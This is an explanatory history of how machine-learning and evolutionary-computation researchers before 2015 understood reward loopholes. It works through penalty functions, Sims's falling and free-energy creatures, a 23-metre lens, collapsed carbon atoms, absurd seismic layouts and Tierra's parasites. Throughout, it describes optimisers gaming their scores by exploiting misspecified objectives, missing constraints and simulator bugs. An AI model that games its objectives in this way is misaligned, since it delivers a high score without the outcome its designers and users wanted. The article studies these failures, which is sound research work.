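# How machine learning and evolutionary computation researchers explained reward loopholes before 2015

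## Objectives, optimisers and loopholes

In machine learning and evolutionary computation, a loophole is a way for a system to score highly on its objective without doing what its designer wanted. The objective is the score that people build or train the system to maximise. In evolutionary computation, a program solves a problem by randomly varying candidate solutions, keeping the better ones and varying those again. Researchers in this field call the objective a fitness function. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, call it a reward function.

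Researchers in both fields found loopholes long before 2015 and usually blamed their own mistakes, such as a poorly written formula or a bug in the simulator. They fixed the mistake and went back to their original work. In this designer's-error view, the fault lies in the objective or the simulator, not in the learning system. From about 2016, writers on AI safety revisited the same cases and treated them as instances of one general problem.

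### Two optimisers and one walker

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for a high score. Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learners go about the search differently, but the same example can illustrate both. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, suggest one in passing: to get a legged robot to walk, measure how far it goes before it falls. Suppose a designer adopts that score for a simulated walker. The simulator records the horizontal distance from the starting line to the foremost point of the body at the moment the torso hits the ground. (The walker's further adventures are invented too.)

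*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) sets out the steps of a genetic algorithm, which run in a loop. The program starts with a population of random candidates, each a string of numbers. For the walker, the numbers might fix the length of each limb and the rhythm of each joint. The program runs every walker in the simulator and records its distance as its fitness. It then picks the walkers that went farthest as parents (selection). It splices the parents' strings together and changes a few numbers at random (mutation) to produce a new generation, which goes through the same test. The loop ends when some candidate is good enough or the designer runs out of time.

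A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error within its own run of experience. In the standard formulation, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out for newcomers, the learner observes a state $s_t$ at each time step $t$ and takes an action $a_t$. One step later it receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, a single number, and finds itself in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and it adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return:

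$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If every trial ends, as a walker's does when it falls, the designer can set $\gamma$ to 1 and add up the rewards.

The two methods can have exactly the same objective. Let $x_t$ be the position of the walker's foremost point at step $t$, and let the reward for each step be the distance gained, $x_{t+1}-x_t$. If the walker falls at step $T$, the rewards sum to $(x_1-x_0)+(x_2-x_1)+\dots+(x_T-x_{T-1})$. The intermediate positions cancel, leaving $x_T-x_0$, the distance covered before the fall, which is also the genetic algorithm's fitness score.

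The genetic algorithm receives a number for each body, and the reinforcement learner receives a number for each step. Neither receives a description of walking. As Barto points out, a reward evaluates the action taken but does not indicate which action would have been best. The designer's knowledge of walking affects the outcome only through these numbers, the simulator and the range of candidates that the program allows.

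Textbooks also used the term "performance measure". In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define it as the criteria by which outside observers judge how successful an agent is. They keep it out of the agent's program, since an agent can do well without explicit knowledge of how people will judge it. A reward function's values, by contrast, go into the learner and drive its learning. But Russell and Norvig also define an ideal rational agent as one that does whatever can be expected to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. Under that definition, a walker that reaches the top score in a ridiculous way is behaving rationally, and any fault lies with whoever wrote the measure. The view that loopholes are the designer's error therefore nearly follows from how the terms are defined.

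### Three kinds of loophole

The designer of the walker can go wrong in the choice of measure, in the code, or by leaving something out.

A loophole can come from the measure itself. Suppose the genetic algorithm scores walkers by how far they have got when they fall, and it breeds a rigid pole six metres tall. The pole tips over and scores six, because its tip lands six metres past the starting line. A rival with legs takes eight half-metre steps, stumbles and scores a little over four. The pole has more offspring, and some of them are taller. The simulator has computed everything correctly and the formula works as written, but it measures the wrong thing. Distance at the moment of falling is only a stand-in for walking, and falling is itself an easy way to cover distance. Karl Sims got a similar result when he first tried to evolve walking creatures for his 1994 work. Lehman and colleagues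 record that he scored them on their average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over.

A defect in the simulator or the scoring code causes a different kind of problem, because the designer may have chosen a sensible measure that the program then fails to compute. Suppose the program checks for a fall fifty times a second by testing whether the torso, which is ten centimetres thick, overlaps the surface of the floor. A torso that drops faster than five metres a second moves more than its own thickness between two checks and can pass through the floor undetected. The walker can reach that speed by coming down from a leap of about 1.3 metres. It then keeps sinking below the floor while drifting forward at perhaps two metres a second. Since the program never registers a fall, a one-minute run ends with a score of about 120 metres.

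Finally, the designer may have omitted a constraint that everyone took for granted. A simulated walker, for example, might have a beautiful gait but legs thirty metres long. It walks, and the physics is right, but nobody can build it. If the walker takes $N$ steps before falling and each stride is 0.8 times the leg length $L$, the score is $0.8NL$. Fifty steps on one-metre legs give 40 metres, and fifty steps on thirty-metre legs give 1,200. The score includes no penalty for longer legs, so as long as they don't reduce the number of steps too much, selection increases $L$ to whatever limit the program imposes.

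Russell (2014) put this in general form in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables and the objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and the result may be highly undesirable if one of those is something people care about. This doesn't always happen, because a variable with no effect on distance, such as the walker's colour, would just drift from one generation to the next. A variable left out of the objective is pushed to an extreme when that improves a variable the objective depends on, even slightly.

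One way to tell the three apart is to imagine building the winning walker and testing it on a real floor with a tape measure. The pole would still score its six metres, so the measure is at fault. The walker that fell through the floor would score next to nothing, so the fault is in the code. The long-legged walker would earn its score by walking, but the designer would object to the length of its legs. Measuring from a different point or letting the body settle before the clock starts would fix the first case, checking for collisions properly would fix the second, and limiting leg length would fix the third.

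The boundaries between these categories are not clean. A limit on leg length could be considered part of a complete objective, in which case an objective without it measures the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues sort their material roughly that way. They give bugs a separate heading and put cases in which the formula lacked some piece of expert knowledge, including an optical design with a lens more than 20 metres thick, under "misspecified fitness functions". This section treats unwritten constraints separately because the designer's mistake is different. In the pole example, the designer wrote a term and misjudged its effect. The leg problem came from a missing term, and rereading the formula would not have revealed it because there is no obvious end to the things a formula might omit. A simulator that leaves out a law of physics is also hard to classify. Its code may do everything its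 author intended, so whether to call the gap a defect or an unwritten constraint is partly a matter of taste.

### When the search is merely stuck

An optimiser can also produce a bad walker because it has not found the good ones. Biologists and computer scientists picture the possible candidates as a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Vié and colleagues compare a genetic algorithm to a party of hikers looking for the highest mountain in a country when each can see only the ground nearby. Going uphill is enough on a smooth landscape with a single peak, but on a rugged one hikers can end up on a minor hill where every nearby step leads down. Using a population gives some protection, because the hikers start in different places and combine what they learn.

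Suppose a reinforcement learner controls a walker with a fixed body and is rewarded for distance. Early on it learns to throw itself forward, which gains two metres. Its first attempts at stepping end in a fall after half a metre, so it goes on diving, although with more practice at stepping it could have learnt to walk forty metres. The designer did not want diving, but the objective is not at fault, because walking would score far higher.

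Comparing scores distinguishes a search that has fallen short from a loophole. Let $U$ be the stated objective, $b$ the behaviour that the optimiser found and $w$ the best version of the wanted behaviour that it could have found. If $U(b)<U(w)$, the search has fallen short. If $U(b)\geq U(w)$ and the designer would still prefer $w$, there is a loophole. More searching can help with the first problem, because the diving walker could discover walking in a longer run, but it tends to make the second worse, because the pole could grow.

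This test is hard to apply because a designer who has never seen a good walker does not know $U(w)$. At first, the designer sees only a silly behaviour and its score. The designer must then judge whether to let the program run for another night or rewrite the objective, and could mistake a loophole for an ordinary tuning problem.

### The words people used

Before 2015 reward loopholes had no standard name, and researchers used a handful of phrases that each implied a slightly different source of the fault. Russell and Norvig warned in a 1995 footnote that "you often get what you ask for", giving the example of a vacuum-cleaning agent that brings in its own dirt. Nearly two decades later Russell restated this more sharply as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

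In reinforcement learning, loopholes often came with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for partial progress that a designer adds to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, referred to "some well-known 'bugs' in reward shaping procedures". "Well-known" implies that by 1999 people in the field already recognised such errors as a family. A year earlier, Randløv and Alstrøm had described a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, in a passage reproduced in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They did not name the phenomenon, but they remarked that their reinforcement function had actually rewarded the circling, which fits the view that loopholes are the designer's error.

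The more colourful expressions are harder to date. On his web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating", but the page is undated, so he may have written this long after he evolved the creatures. Lehman and colleagues wrote of evolution "outsmarting" researchers, but they put the word in quotation marks and acknowledged elsewhere that evolution has no foresight or intentions.

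| Phrase | Where it puts the fault | Dated use |
|---|---|---|
| "You get what you ask for" | The person who chose the measure | 1995, Russell and Norvig; 2014, Russell |
| Shaping error | The extra reward for partial progress | 1999, Ng and colleagues, as "bugs" |
| Fitness-function bug | The scoring formula | 2018, Lehman and colleagues, as "misspecified fitness functions" |
| Cheating | The evolved system, as a joke | Undated, Sims; 2018, Lehman and colleagues, as "cheat" |
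| Evolution outwitting its designer | Nobody; evolution gets the credit | 2018, Lehman and colleagues, as "outsmarting" |

"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" became the usual names only after 2015, and even then usage varied. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues with "reward gaming" in its title.

The dates of the sources matter because the evidence varies in quality. A paper or textbook from the 1990s shows what its authors thought at the time, or at least what they chose to publish. Later recollections are weaker evidence. They can preserve events that never reached a journal, but the person recalling them knows how things turned out, may have told the story many times, and tends to use the vocabulary of the year of writing. Lehman and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts and checked facts, then chose what they called a "greatest hits"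 selection from 90 submissions, which favours good stories over typical ones. Their fact-checking makes it fairly safe to believe that Sims's creatures fell over, but it is a poorer guide to whether anyone in 1994 thought of the falling as cheating, or as anything more than a nuisance to fix before the next run.

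## Penalty functions and forbidden solutions, 1970s to 2002

A simulated walker with thirty-metre legs breaks a limit that its designer never wrote down. If the designer now adds a rule that no leg may be longer than one metre, a genetic algorithm has no obvious place for it. Crossover and mutation change numbers without regard to what they represent, so two parents with legs within the limit can produce a child with legs over it, and if that child travels farther, it will leave more offspring. Researchers call a candidate feasible if it satisfies every constraint and infeasible if it breaks any.

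Forbidden solutions became a problem when engineers began using genetic algorithms. John Holland designed the algorithms to study adaptation in natural systems, in work he published in 1975, but Vié and colleagues note that people developed most later versions for optimisation. Engineering problems have limits on weight, stress, cost and size, and the best design often lies at or near one of those limits. To handle them, genetic-algorithm researchers borrowed a standard tool from numerical optimisation, the penalty function, which worsens a candidate's score in proportion to how far it breaks a constraint. After that, a high-scoring forbidden solution usually meant that someone had set the penalty too low.

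### The price of breaking a rule

Suppose the aim is to make $f(x)$ as small as possible while keeping each of several quantities $g_i(x)$ at or below zero. The penalised objective is

$$F(x)=f(x)+\sum_i r_i\,\max\bigl(0,\,g_i(x)\bigr)^p$$

A feasible candidate has no penalty, because every $\max$ term is zero. An infeasible candidate's penalty depends on the size of each violation, the weight $r_i$ the designer gave that constraint, and the power $p$, usually 1 or 2.

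A small example shows what the weight does. Minimise $x^2$ subject to $x\geq 1$. The answer is $x=1$, with a score of 1; without the constraint it would be $x=0$. With a quadratic penalty, the objective for $x<1$ becomes

$$F(x)=x^2+r(1-x)^2$$

Setting the derivative, $2x-2r(1-x)$, to zero gives $x=r/(1+r)$. The score there is also $r/(1+r)$, which is always less than 1. Some forbidden candidate therefore beats the best permitted one at any weight, although a large weight keeps the violation small.

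With a linear penalty, $r(1-x)$, the derivative below $x=1$ is instead $2x-r$. If $r$ is less than 2, the optimum is $x=r/2$, which is forbidden. If $r$ is at least 2, the score improves as $x$ rises to 1 and worsens beyond it, so the optimum is exactly 1.

| Weight $r$ | Optimum with quadratic penalty | Optimum with linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
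| 99 | 0.99 | 1 |

Starting from $x=1$, violating the constraint by a small amount $\delta$ lowers $x^2$ by about $2\delta$. The linear penalty adds $r\delta$, so a weight of 2 or more removes the gain. The quadratic penalty adds only $r\delta^2$, which is less than the gain when $\delta$ is small enough. In practice a one per cent violation may not matter, and a designer who minds it can tighten the constraint slightly. With $r=99$, requiring $x\geq 100/99$ puts the quadratic optimum at exactly 1.

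The right penalty depends on how much a solution gains by breaking the constraint, which the designer seldom knows in advance. At fifty steps, the long-legged walker gains 40 metres of distance for every extra metre of leg, so a linear penalty of 50 points per excess metre holds the legs at their limit. Later in the run, evolution produces a walker that manages a hundred steps, and an extra metre of leg now earns 80 points. The long legs come back because better walking has raised the reward for breaking the constraint while the penalty has stayed the same.

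### Too weak and too strong

The simplest scheme, the static penalty, keeps the weight fixed for the whole run. The designer guesses a weight, checks the best solution the run produces, and raises the weight if that solution breaks a constraint. This is tedious with one constraint, and with ten, each needing its own weight, choosing the weights becomes a second optimisation problem.

Dynamic penalties raise the weight as the generations pass. If the weight in the quadratic example equals the generation number, the optimum is 0.5 in generation 1 and 0.99 in generation 99, so the search can range outside the permitted region at first but is later pushed towards it. Jeffrey Joines and Christopher Houck proposed a scheme of this kind in 1994. Adaptive penalties adjust the weight according to the state of the search. In 1992, James Bean and Atidel Ben Hadj-Alouane proposed a rule that lowers the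 weight if the best candidate has been feasible for a set number of generations, and raises it if the best candidate has been infeasible throughout them.

It may seem simpler to make the weight enormous and leave it there. The trouble is that forbidden candidates can be useful on the way to good permitted ones. Change the example so that $x$ may lie anywhere from 1 to 1.5, or at 3 and above, with everything else forbidden. The best answer is still $x=1$. Suppose that the search starts above 3, moves in steps of at most 0.5 and keeps only improvements, and that the linear penalty depends on the distance to the nearest permitted point. With $r=4$, the score falls from 9 at $x=3$ to 8.25 at $x=2.5$, then to 6 at $x=2$ and 2.25 at $x=1.5$, and the search walks across the gap and on to $x=1$. With $r=100$, a step from 3 to 2.9 raises the score from 9 to 18.41. The search stops at 3, with a perfectly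 legal answer nine times worse than the best one. (Here any weight between 2 and 4.5 works, which nobody would know without having solved the problem first.)

The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. In *Some Guidelines for Genetic Algorithms with Penalty Functions*, Richardson, Palmer and colleagues (1989) advised basing the penalty on a candidate's distance from feasibility rather than on the number of constraints it breaks. In the original example, where lower scores are better, a flat penalty of 5 for any $x$ below 1 gives $x=0.9$ a score of 5.81 and $x=0.1$ a score of 5.01. The permitted answer at $x=1$ would still beat both, but among forbidden candidates, selection favours those farther from it.

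### Doing without the weight

Researchers also looked for ways to drop the penalty weight. The simplest was the "death penalty", which discards every infeasible candidate. It needs no tuning and works when feasible candidates are plentiful. If only one random candidate in a million is feasible, a population of a hundred would need about 10,000 generations of random guesses, on average, to find one, and the discarded candidates provide no information about where to look.

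A gentler method, repair, changes an infeasible candidate into a feasible one, for instance by moving $x=0.4$ up to $x=1$, and then scores the result. Someone has to know how to fix the candidate, which is easy for a number that is too small and much harder for a timetable. Another approach uses operators that cannot produce a violation. Zbigniew Michalewicz, who worked on constraint handling throughout the 1990s, used this approach for linear constraints. If two points satisfy such constraints, so does every point on the line between them, so a crossover that averages two feasible parents always produces a feasible child.

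Kalyanmoy Deb's feasibility rules, published in 2000, compare candidates in pairs. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one, the better objective wins between two feasible candidates, and the smaller violation wins between two infeasible ones. The rules never add a violation to an objective, so they need no weight to convert one into the other. But like a very large penalty, they never let an infeasible candidate beat a feasible one, so in the example with the gap, $x=3$ always beats $x=2.9$.

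Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao's stochastic ranking uses randomness to relax this. The program sorts the population by comparing neighbours in a list. When at least one of the two is infeasible, it compares them on the objective alone with a fixed probability, and otherwise on the size of their violations. Runarsson and Yao favoured a probability a little under one half, so that an infeasible solution with a good objective value often ranks ahead, while selection still favours feasibility overall. The designer must again set a parameter, but it no longer depends on the units of the problem. By 2002 there were enough such methods for Carlos Coello Coello to publish a long survey that sorted them into families, including penalties, repair, special operators and the separation of objective from constraints.

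*Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* (Schoenauer and Sebag, 2002) describes a case that shows how much a good method could gain. Sebag and a colleague, A. Ratle, wanted a formula for the force on a hard point pressed into a material, given the material's properties and the depth and speed of the indentation. They used genetic programming, which evolves expressions instead of strings of numbers. Most random expressions are physically meaningless because they add quantities with different units, such as metres and seconds. Other researchers had penalised such expressions, but Sebag and Ratle wrote a grammar that could not generate them. The grammar describes each unit by its powers of mass, length and time, so that the newton is $(1,1,-2)$, and allows addition only between expressions with the same three powers.

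Restricting the search with a grammar cut the number of possible candidates from 820,125 to 24 for expressions up to 10 levels deep, and from about $3.5\times10^{23}$ to $1.0\times10^{14}$ at 34 levels. The results beat those of an unrestricted search by an average of six standard deviations. This comparison does not measure the advantage over a penalty, though Schoenauer and Sebag state that restricting the search is more efficient where it is possible. The grammar at first produced overly long expressions and a starting population with too little variety, so the researchers had to devise a new way of generating the population.

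All these methods take the list of constraints as given. Some constraints, such as the rule against adding metres to seconds, are already written down and easy to check. But a genetic algorithm can exploit a missing constraint as easily as one with a low weight, and changing $r$ doesn't help because the sum has no term for the missing constraint.

### The lens with no size limit

The giant lens in the collection by Lehman and colleagues was more than 20 metres thick, but it met its formal specification, which came from a friendly competition at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. Entrants had to design a system of four lenses of ordinary glass with a combined focal length of 100 millimetres and as little blur as possible, averaged over three angles of incoming light. The rules, reproduced in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and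 Parizeau, 2002), required glass at least 2 millimetres thick and distortion below one per cent, but set "no upper limit on the size of the lens".

Beaulieu and colleagues handled the written constraints with the tools of the time. When a candidate had overlapping lenses, the program corrected the diameters, gaps or thicknesses until the system could physically exist. For distortion they used a penalty that multiplies instead of adding. A lens with blur $b$ and distortion of $d$ per cent has fitness

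$$\frac{1}{1+b}\ \text{ if } d\leq 1,\qquad \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{1+b}\ \text{ if } d>1$$

Because blur is measured in millimetres, this penalty is severe. The best human design had a blur of 0.0024 millimetres. Even a lens with no blur could beat it only with a distortion below 1.0024 per cent, so there was almost nothing to gain by exceeding the distortion limit. None of the best evolved lenses exceeded it.

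The 2002 program allowed thicknesses between 2 and 250 millimetres, a range that Beaulieu and colleagues chose to include every physically feasible design. Their best lens from the genetic algorithm had 23 per cent less blur than the experts' best, but it was also longer. Its first element was 174 millimetres thick, against 2 millimetres in the human design, and the listed thicknesses and gaps add up to about 59 centimetres, against about 34. The search range limited the size of the lens, though nobody had set it for that purpose.

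A later run went far past those limits. Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, show the result on a slide next to a plot from November 2004, with the comment "23 meters long!" The lens had a blur of 0.00167 millimetres, 23 per cent below the 0.00218 they give for the best 1990 entry. Lehman and colleagues describe the improvement as a factor of two, but these figures do not support that. The factor of two may come from a different lens that Gagné's group evolved, whose nominal performance was almost twice as good as an expert's.

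Whether the giant lens exploited a loophole depends on whose wishes count. The organisers had considered size and deliberately left it open, and human entrants knew it. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), a paper from the following round of discussion, states in its abstract that its solution is not practical and that the problem did not require a practical one. By the rules of the contest, the 23-metre lens was a better entry. Gagné and his colleagues treated it that way in 2007, when they entered it in a competition for evolved results that rival human work. Their written entry presents the design as significantly better than those of 1990 and leaves out its length. All four later co-authored the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which counts the same lens among the mistakes.

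A size limit would have ruled out the 23-metre lens, but the group's other evolved lens met its size limits and was still far more sensitive to manufacturing errors than an expert's design. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, describe a practical imaging problem with a full set of mechanical constraints, including a total length under 44 millimetres and elements under 30 millimetres across. The evolved lens met the specification and on paper focused light into a spot about half the size of the expert's. When they simulated small manufacturing errors, the worst single error enlarged the expert's spot by 109 per cent and the evolved lens's by 1,500 per cent. With all the errors combined, the average increases over twenty simulated copies of each lens were 300 and 850 per cent. They estimated that, with those errors, nine in ten copies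 of the expert's lens would have a spot smaller than 32 micrometres, compared with 63 for the evolved lens.

The program had no requirement that a factory be able to make the lens. Thibault and colleagues were not very surprised by the result. They explained that an optical designer rejects such shapes from experience, and that lens shape is hard to quantify because it depends on the designer's personal feeling. They proposed adding tolerance to manufacturing errors as another objective, which would probably have worked, but they specified this requirement only after a lens had violated it.

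### Carbon atoms on a single point

Lehman and colleagues report that William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, something like the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a genetic algorithm used the energy calculated from that model as its fitness function. The algorithm found very low energies by putting all the atoms in the same place.

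The physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" The programmers replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists changed the model to rule out overlapping atoms, but the next run found a low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues give no source paper or date for the episode, so the account rests on recollection.

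They don't name the energy model either, but it is easy to see how a respectable one could fail like this. A classic formula for the energy of two atoms a distance $d$ apart, the Buckingham potential, is

$$V(d)=Ae^{-Bd}-\frac{C}{d^6}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. The exponential term represents repulsion and the other term attraction. At ordinary distances the formula gives sensible answers. As $d$ shrinks to zero, however, the repulsion rises no higher than $A$ while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy plunges towards minus infinity. A physicist who starts from plausible arrangements may use the formula for years without going anywhere near that region. An optimiser that can place atoms anywhere will go there if it can reach it, because that is where the formula has its minimum.

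Both sides in the carbon dispute had a point. The model had passed its tests, but only on arrangements that physicists had thought worth testing. The genetic algorithm had minimised the energy it was given, as its programmers promised. A penalty for atoms closer together than some minimum distance would have taken one line of code, but nobody wrote it because nobody in the project had imagined that a physicist would need to be told about such a limit. One could also class the failure as a simulator defect, as the retort about the edge condition does, but that leaves the physicists to find the next such condition by themselves.

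### Rock layouts that outscored the truth

The geological case is the best documented because one of the researchers involved published it at the time and later described it again. It first appeared in 1999, in a paper by Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues. *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* quotes a saying about evolutionary algorithms (EAs) that was then common among practitioners: "If there is a bug in your fitness function, the EA will find it." The idea of a fitness-function bug was therefore already familiar almost twenty years before Lehman and colleagues collected their anecdotes.

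The aim was to map underground rock for oil prospecting. A crew sets off an explosion near the surface and records the echoes from boundaries between layers. Sound travels at different speeds in different rock, so the task is to find an arrangement of speeds that would explain the recordings. Each candidate solution was a list of points, each with its own speed, and every spot underground took the speed of its nearest point. This let the program build almost any layout out of many-sided blocks, whereas earlier work had mostly fixed the layout or assumed smooth curves.

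The direct way to score a layout was to simulate the explosion and add up the squared differences between the simulated and real echoes. The other way, called semblance, reconstructs images of the underground from the recordings and checks whether reflections line up horizontally, as they should if the assumed speeds are right. Semblance took about a tenth of the computing time, and the geologists thought it more robust. The team tried it first on realistic models, and Schoenauer and Sebag call the results "disastrous". The program found absurd layouts that a beginner in geophysics would have rejected, with features such as a band of very slow rock between two very fast ones.

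The team knew the true layout's score because the recordings came from a synthetic model of the underground that geologists had designed. Some of the absurd layouts had better semblance than the true one, so the search getting stuck could not fully explain them.

The team also knew the literature on constraints. Marc Schoenauer, a co-author of the 1999 paper, had written a review of constraint handling with Michalewicz in 1996, which the paper cites. He knew how to penalise a forbidden solution, but it was difficult to specify what to forbid. Schoenauer and Sebag list some of what experts know: speeds do not jump sharply from block to block, and deep rock cannot be slow. They considered such knowledge very hard to build into the program. A limit on jumps, for example, would need a threshold, yet the boundaries that the survey is meant to find are themselves changes in speed.

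The program scored layouts by semblance for five to ten generations, then by comparison of echoes for two to five, and kept alternating. A layout that scored well only because of a quirk of semblance would usually do badly in the next phase, while one close to the truth would do well in both, so the geologists did not need a list of absurd layouts. On part of the synthetic model, the best results had an average error of about 12 per cent, and under 5 per cent over three-quarters of the area. The run took 200 hours on a workstation of the day, but the geologists found the results very encouraging.

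Schoenauer and Sebag remark that "EAs lack common sense." They observe that researchers tend to treat the objective function as a starting point and never discuss it, although it may already reflect a simplification or a bad decision by the engineer who set up the problem. Even a widely accepted objective may depend on common-sense rules that its usual users apply without noticing. Semblance, for example, had worked for geologists because they chose which layouts to try.

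## Artificial life and surprise as a scientific result, 1987 to 2001

The geologists needed a map of the rock, so a layout that no geologist would believe was useless, however well it scored. Researchers in artificial life often had no such practical goal. They built populations of programs or simulated animals to see what evolution would do, and an unplanned outcome could be a paper's main finding. But when the programs or animals evolved a way around a rule that an experiment depended on, the researchers patched their systems just as engineers did.

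### Langton's workshop and the meaning of emergence

Artificial life took its name from a workshop that the computer scientist Christopher Langton organised at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in September 1987. Langton argued that biology had only one example to study, the carbon-based life on Earth, and mostly studied it by taking it apart. He proposed that researchers instead abstract the principles behind living things and recreate them in another medium, such as a computer. They could then study life on Earth as one case among the possible forms of life.

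Langton recommended populations of simple programs, each with rules for responding to its immediate surroundings, with no program directing the others and no rule for the behaviour of the whole. Any pattern in the whole was then "emergent". A favourite example was the flock of simulated birds that Craig Reynolds published in the same year. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, lists its three rules: each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, towards its neighbours' average heading and towards their average position. The flock parts around an obstacle and closes up again on the far side, although none of the rules describes the flock as a whole.

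Artificial life researchers took an unplanned outcome as a sign that their method worked. Reynolds could report the parting of the flock as a result because he had not written it into his code. Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, describes the emphasis of this period as "getting the system to evolve in new directions". The central term, emergence, stayed vague, and Gershenson (2021), in *Emergence in artificial life*, notes that it still has no agreed definition.

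Researchers also disagreed about whether their programs were alive. Penny divides them into "hard" Alifers, who held that self-replicating digital organisms are alive in every sense, and "soft" ones, who saw them only as useful simulations of biological dynamics. On the hard view, a program that thrives by exploiting an oddity of its computer is an organism adapted to its habitat, whereas on the soft view a researcher has to ask whether the oddity corresponds to anything in biology before drawing a lesson from it.

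### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray first ran his program Tierra in January 1990. It had no task and no fitness function. Its organisms were short programs that competed for processor time and memory. Lehman and colleagues compare systems like Tierra to natural selection, in which organisms compete for limited resources, and the usual genetic algorithm to horse breeding, in which people choose the parents.

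Ray started with one 80-instruction program that he had written by hand to copy itself into free memory. Each copy got regular turns on the processor and made more copies, and the system mutated programs by flipping bits at random. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed programs, generally starting with the oldest. Programs that copied themselves quickly therefore tended to become common, though the system did not score them.

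Two features of Ray's design made parasites possible. A program could read and run the instructions in another program's memory, though it could not overwrite them. Also, a jump instruction specified its destination by a short pattern instead of an address, and the processor went to the nearest matching pattern in memory, even if it belonged to another program.

Before copying itself, the ancestral program measured its own length by finding the patterns that marked its beginning and end. A mutation could turn a pattern in the middle into the end pattern, so that the program measured 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those. The short offspring lacked the copying routine, but when it called for one, the search continued into the surrounding memory and often found a neighbour's, which copied the short program just as well. This parasite had only 45 instructions to copy, so it produced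 each offspring faster than its host did. Its numbers still depended on the hosts, because it could not reproduce without a copying routine within reach.

Later in Ray's runs, some hosts became resistant to the parasites. Programs called "hyper-parasites" also appeared. When a parasite ran their code, they captured its processor time and used it to copy themselves. Ray had designed none of this, and he presented it as an ecology that had evolved from a single self-copying program.

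The parasite is not a loophole, because Ray had not asked for any behaviour in particular. A programmer who wanted the shortest possible self-copying program would have seen it differently. That programmer would have complained that the 45-instruction winner could not copy itself at all without borrowing, and would probably have banned programs from running each other's code. (Tierra did eventually produce complete self-copiers only 22 instructions long.)

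Ray did not specify a fitness function, but his design choices still affected which programs succeeded. If every program gets equal turns on the processor, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. Ray could remove that advantage by making the turns proportional to length. *Creativity in Evolution*, a chapter on what a creative evolutionary process requires, accordingly stresses the design of the environment as well as that of the individuals. Ray, however, gave evolution most of the credit, calling it "the greatest creative process that we know" in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*.

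### Sims's creatures, in 1994 and in memory

Karl Sims evolved his creatures to perform a task, so a surprise could be a nuisance. Each creature had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a network of simple functions that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. A genetic algorithm varied the body and the network together. Sims typically evolved a population of 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, keeping the best fifth from each generation. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors of a supercomputer.

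Lehman, Sims and colleagues describe the walking score as average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Tall towers did well because they could score by falling over. If the score follows the centre of mass, a rigid tower of height $H$ that topples about its foot moves that point $H/2$ along the ground. Its average velocity over ten seconds is $H/20$, so a tower 20 metres tall averages a metre a second without any muscles or control. Some of Sims's towers also somersaulted as they landed, which carried them farther.

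Sims removed the advantage that tall creatures gained from falling over by letting every creature collapse before the test began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum height, and measured movement only after that.

The swimmers exploited the way the simulator calculated motion. A simulator advances in short time steps, and Sims's first version used Euler's method, which assumes that the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step hold until its end. For a part that swings on a spring, with position $x$, velocity $v$, angular frequency $\omega$ and time step $h$, the rule is $x_{n+1}=x_n+hv_n$ and $v_{n+1}=v_n-h\omega^2x_n$. Squaring and adding gives

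$$v_{n+1}^2+\omega^2x_{n+1}^2=(1+\omega^2h^2)\,(v_n^2+\omega^2x_n^2)$$

The quantity on each side is proportional to the energy of the swinging part, which should stay constant but grows at every step. With time steps of a thousandth of a second and no water resistance, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy each second, which might go unnoticed. A part that swings ten times a second has about fifty times as much energy after each second. Sims's swimmers gained "free energy" in a similar way, by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, and it pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

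The jumpers found a fault in the code for collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims patched both faults, after which the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. (Towers came back in later work by Peter Krcah, who bred creatures to jump.)

These stories first appeared in this detail in 2018. Sims published two papers on the creatures in 1994, one for computer-graphics researchers and one for the fourth artificial-life workshop, but they contain much less detail.

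| Exploit | What the 1994 papers contain | What the 2018 collection adds |
|---|---|---|
| Falling instead of walking | A remark that preventing it "can be necessary", and the settling period | Tall, rigid bodies in Sims's own runs, some of which somersaulted |
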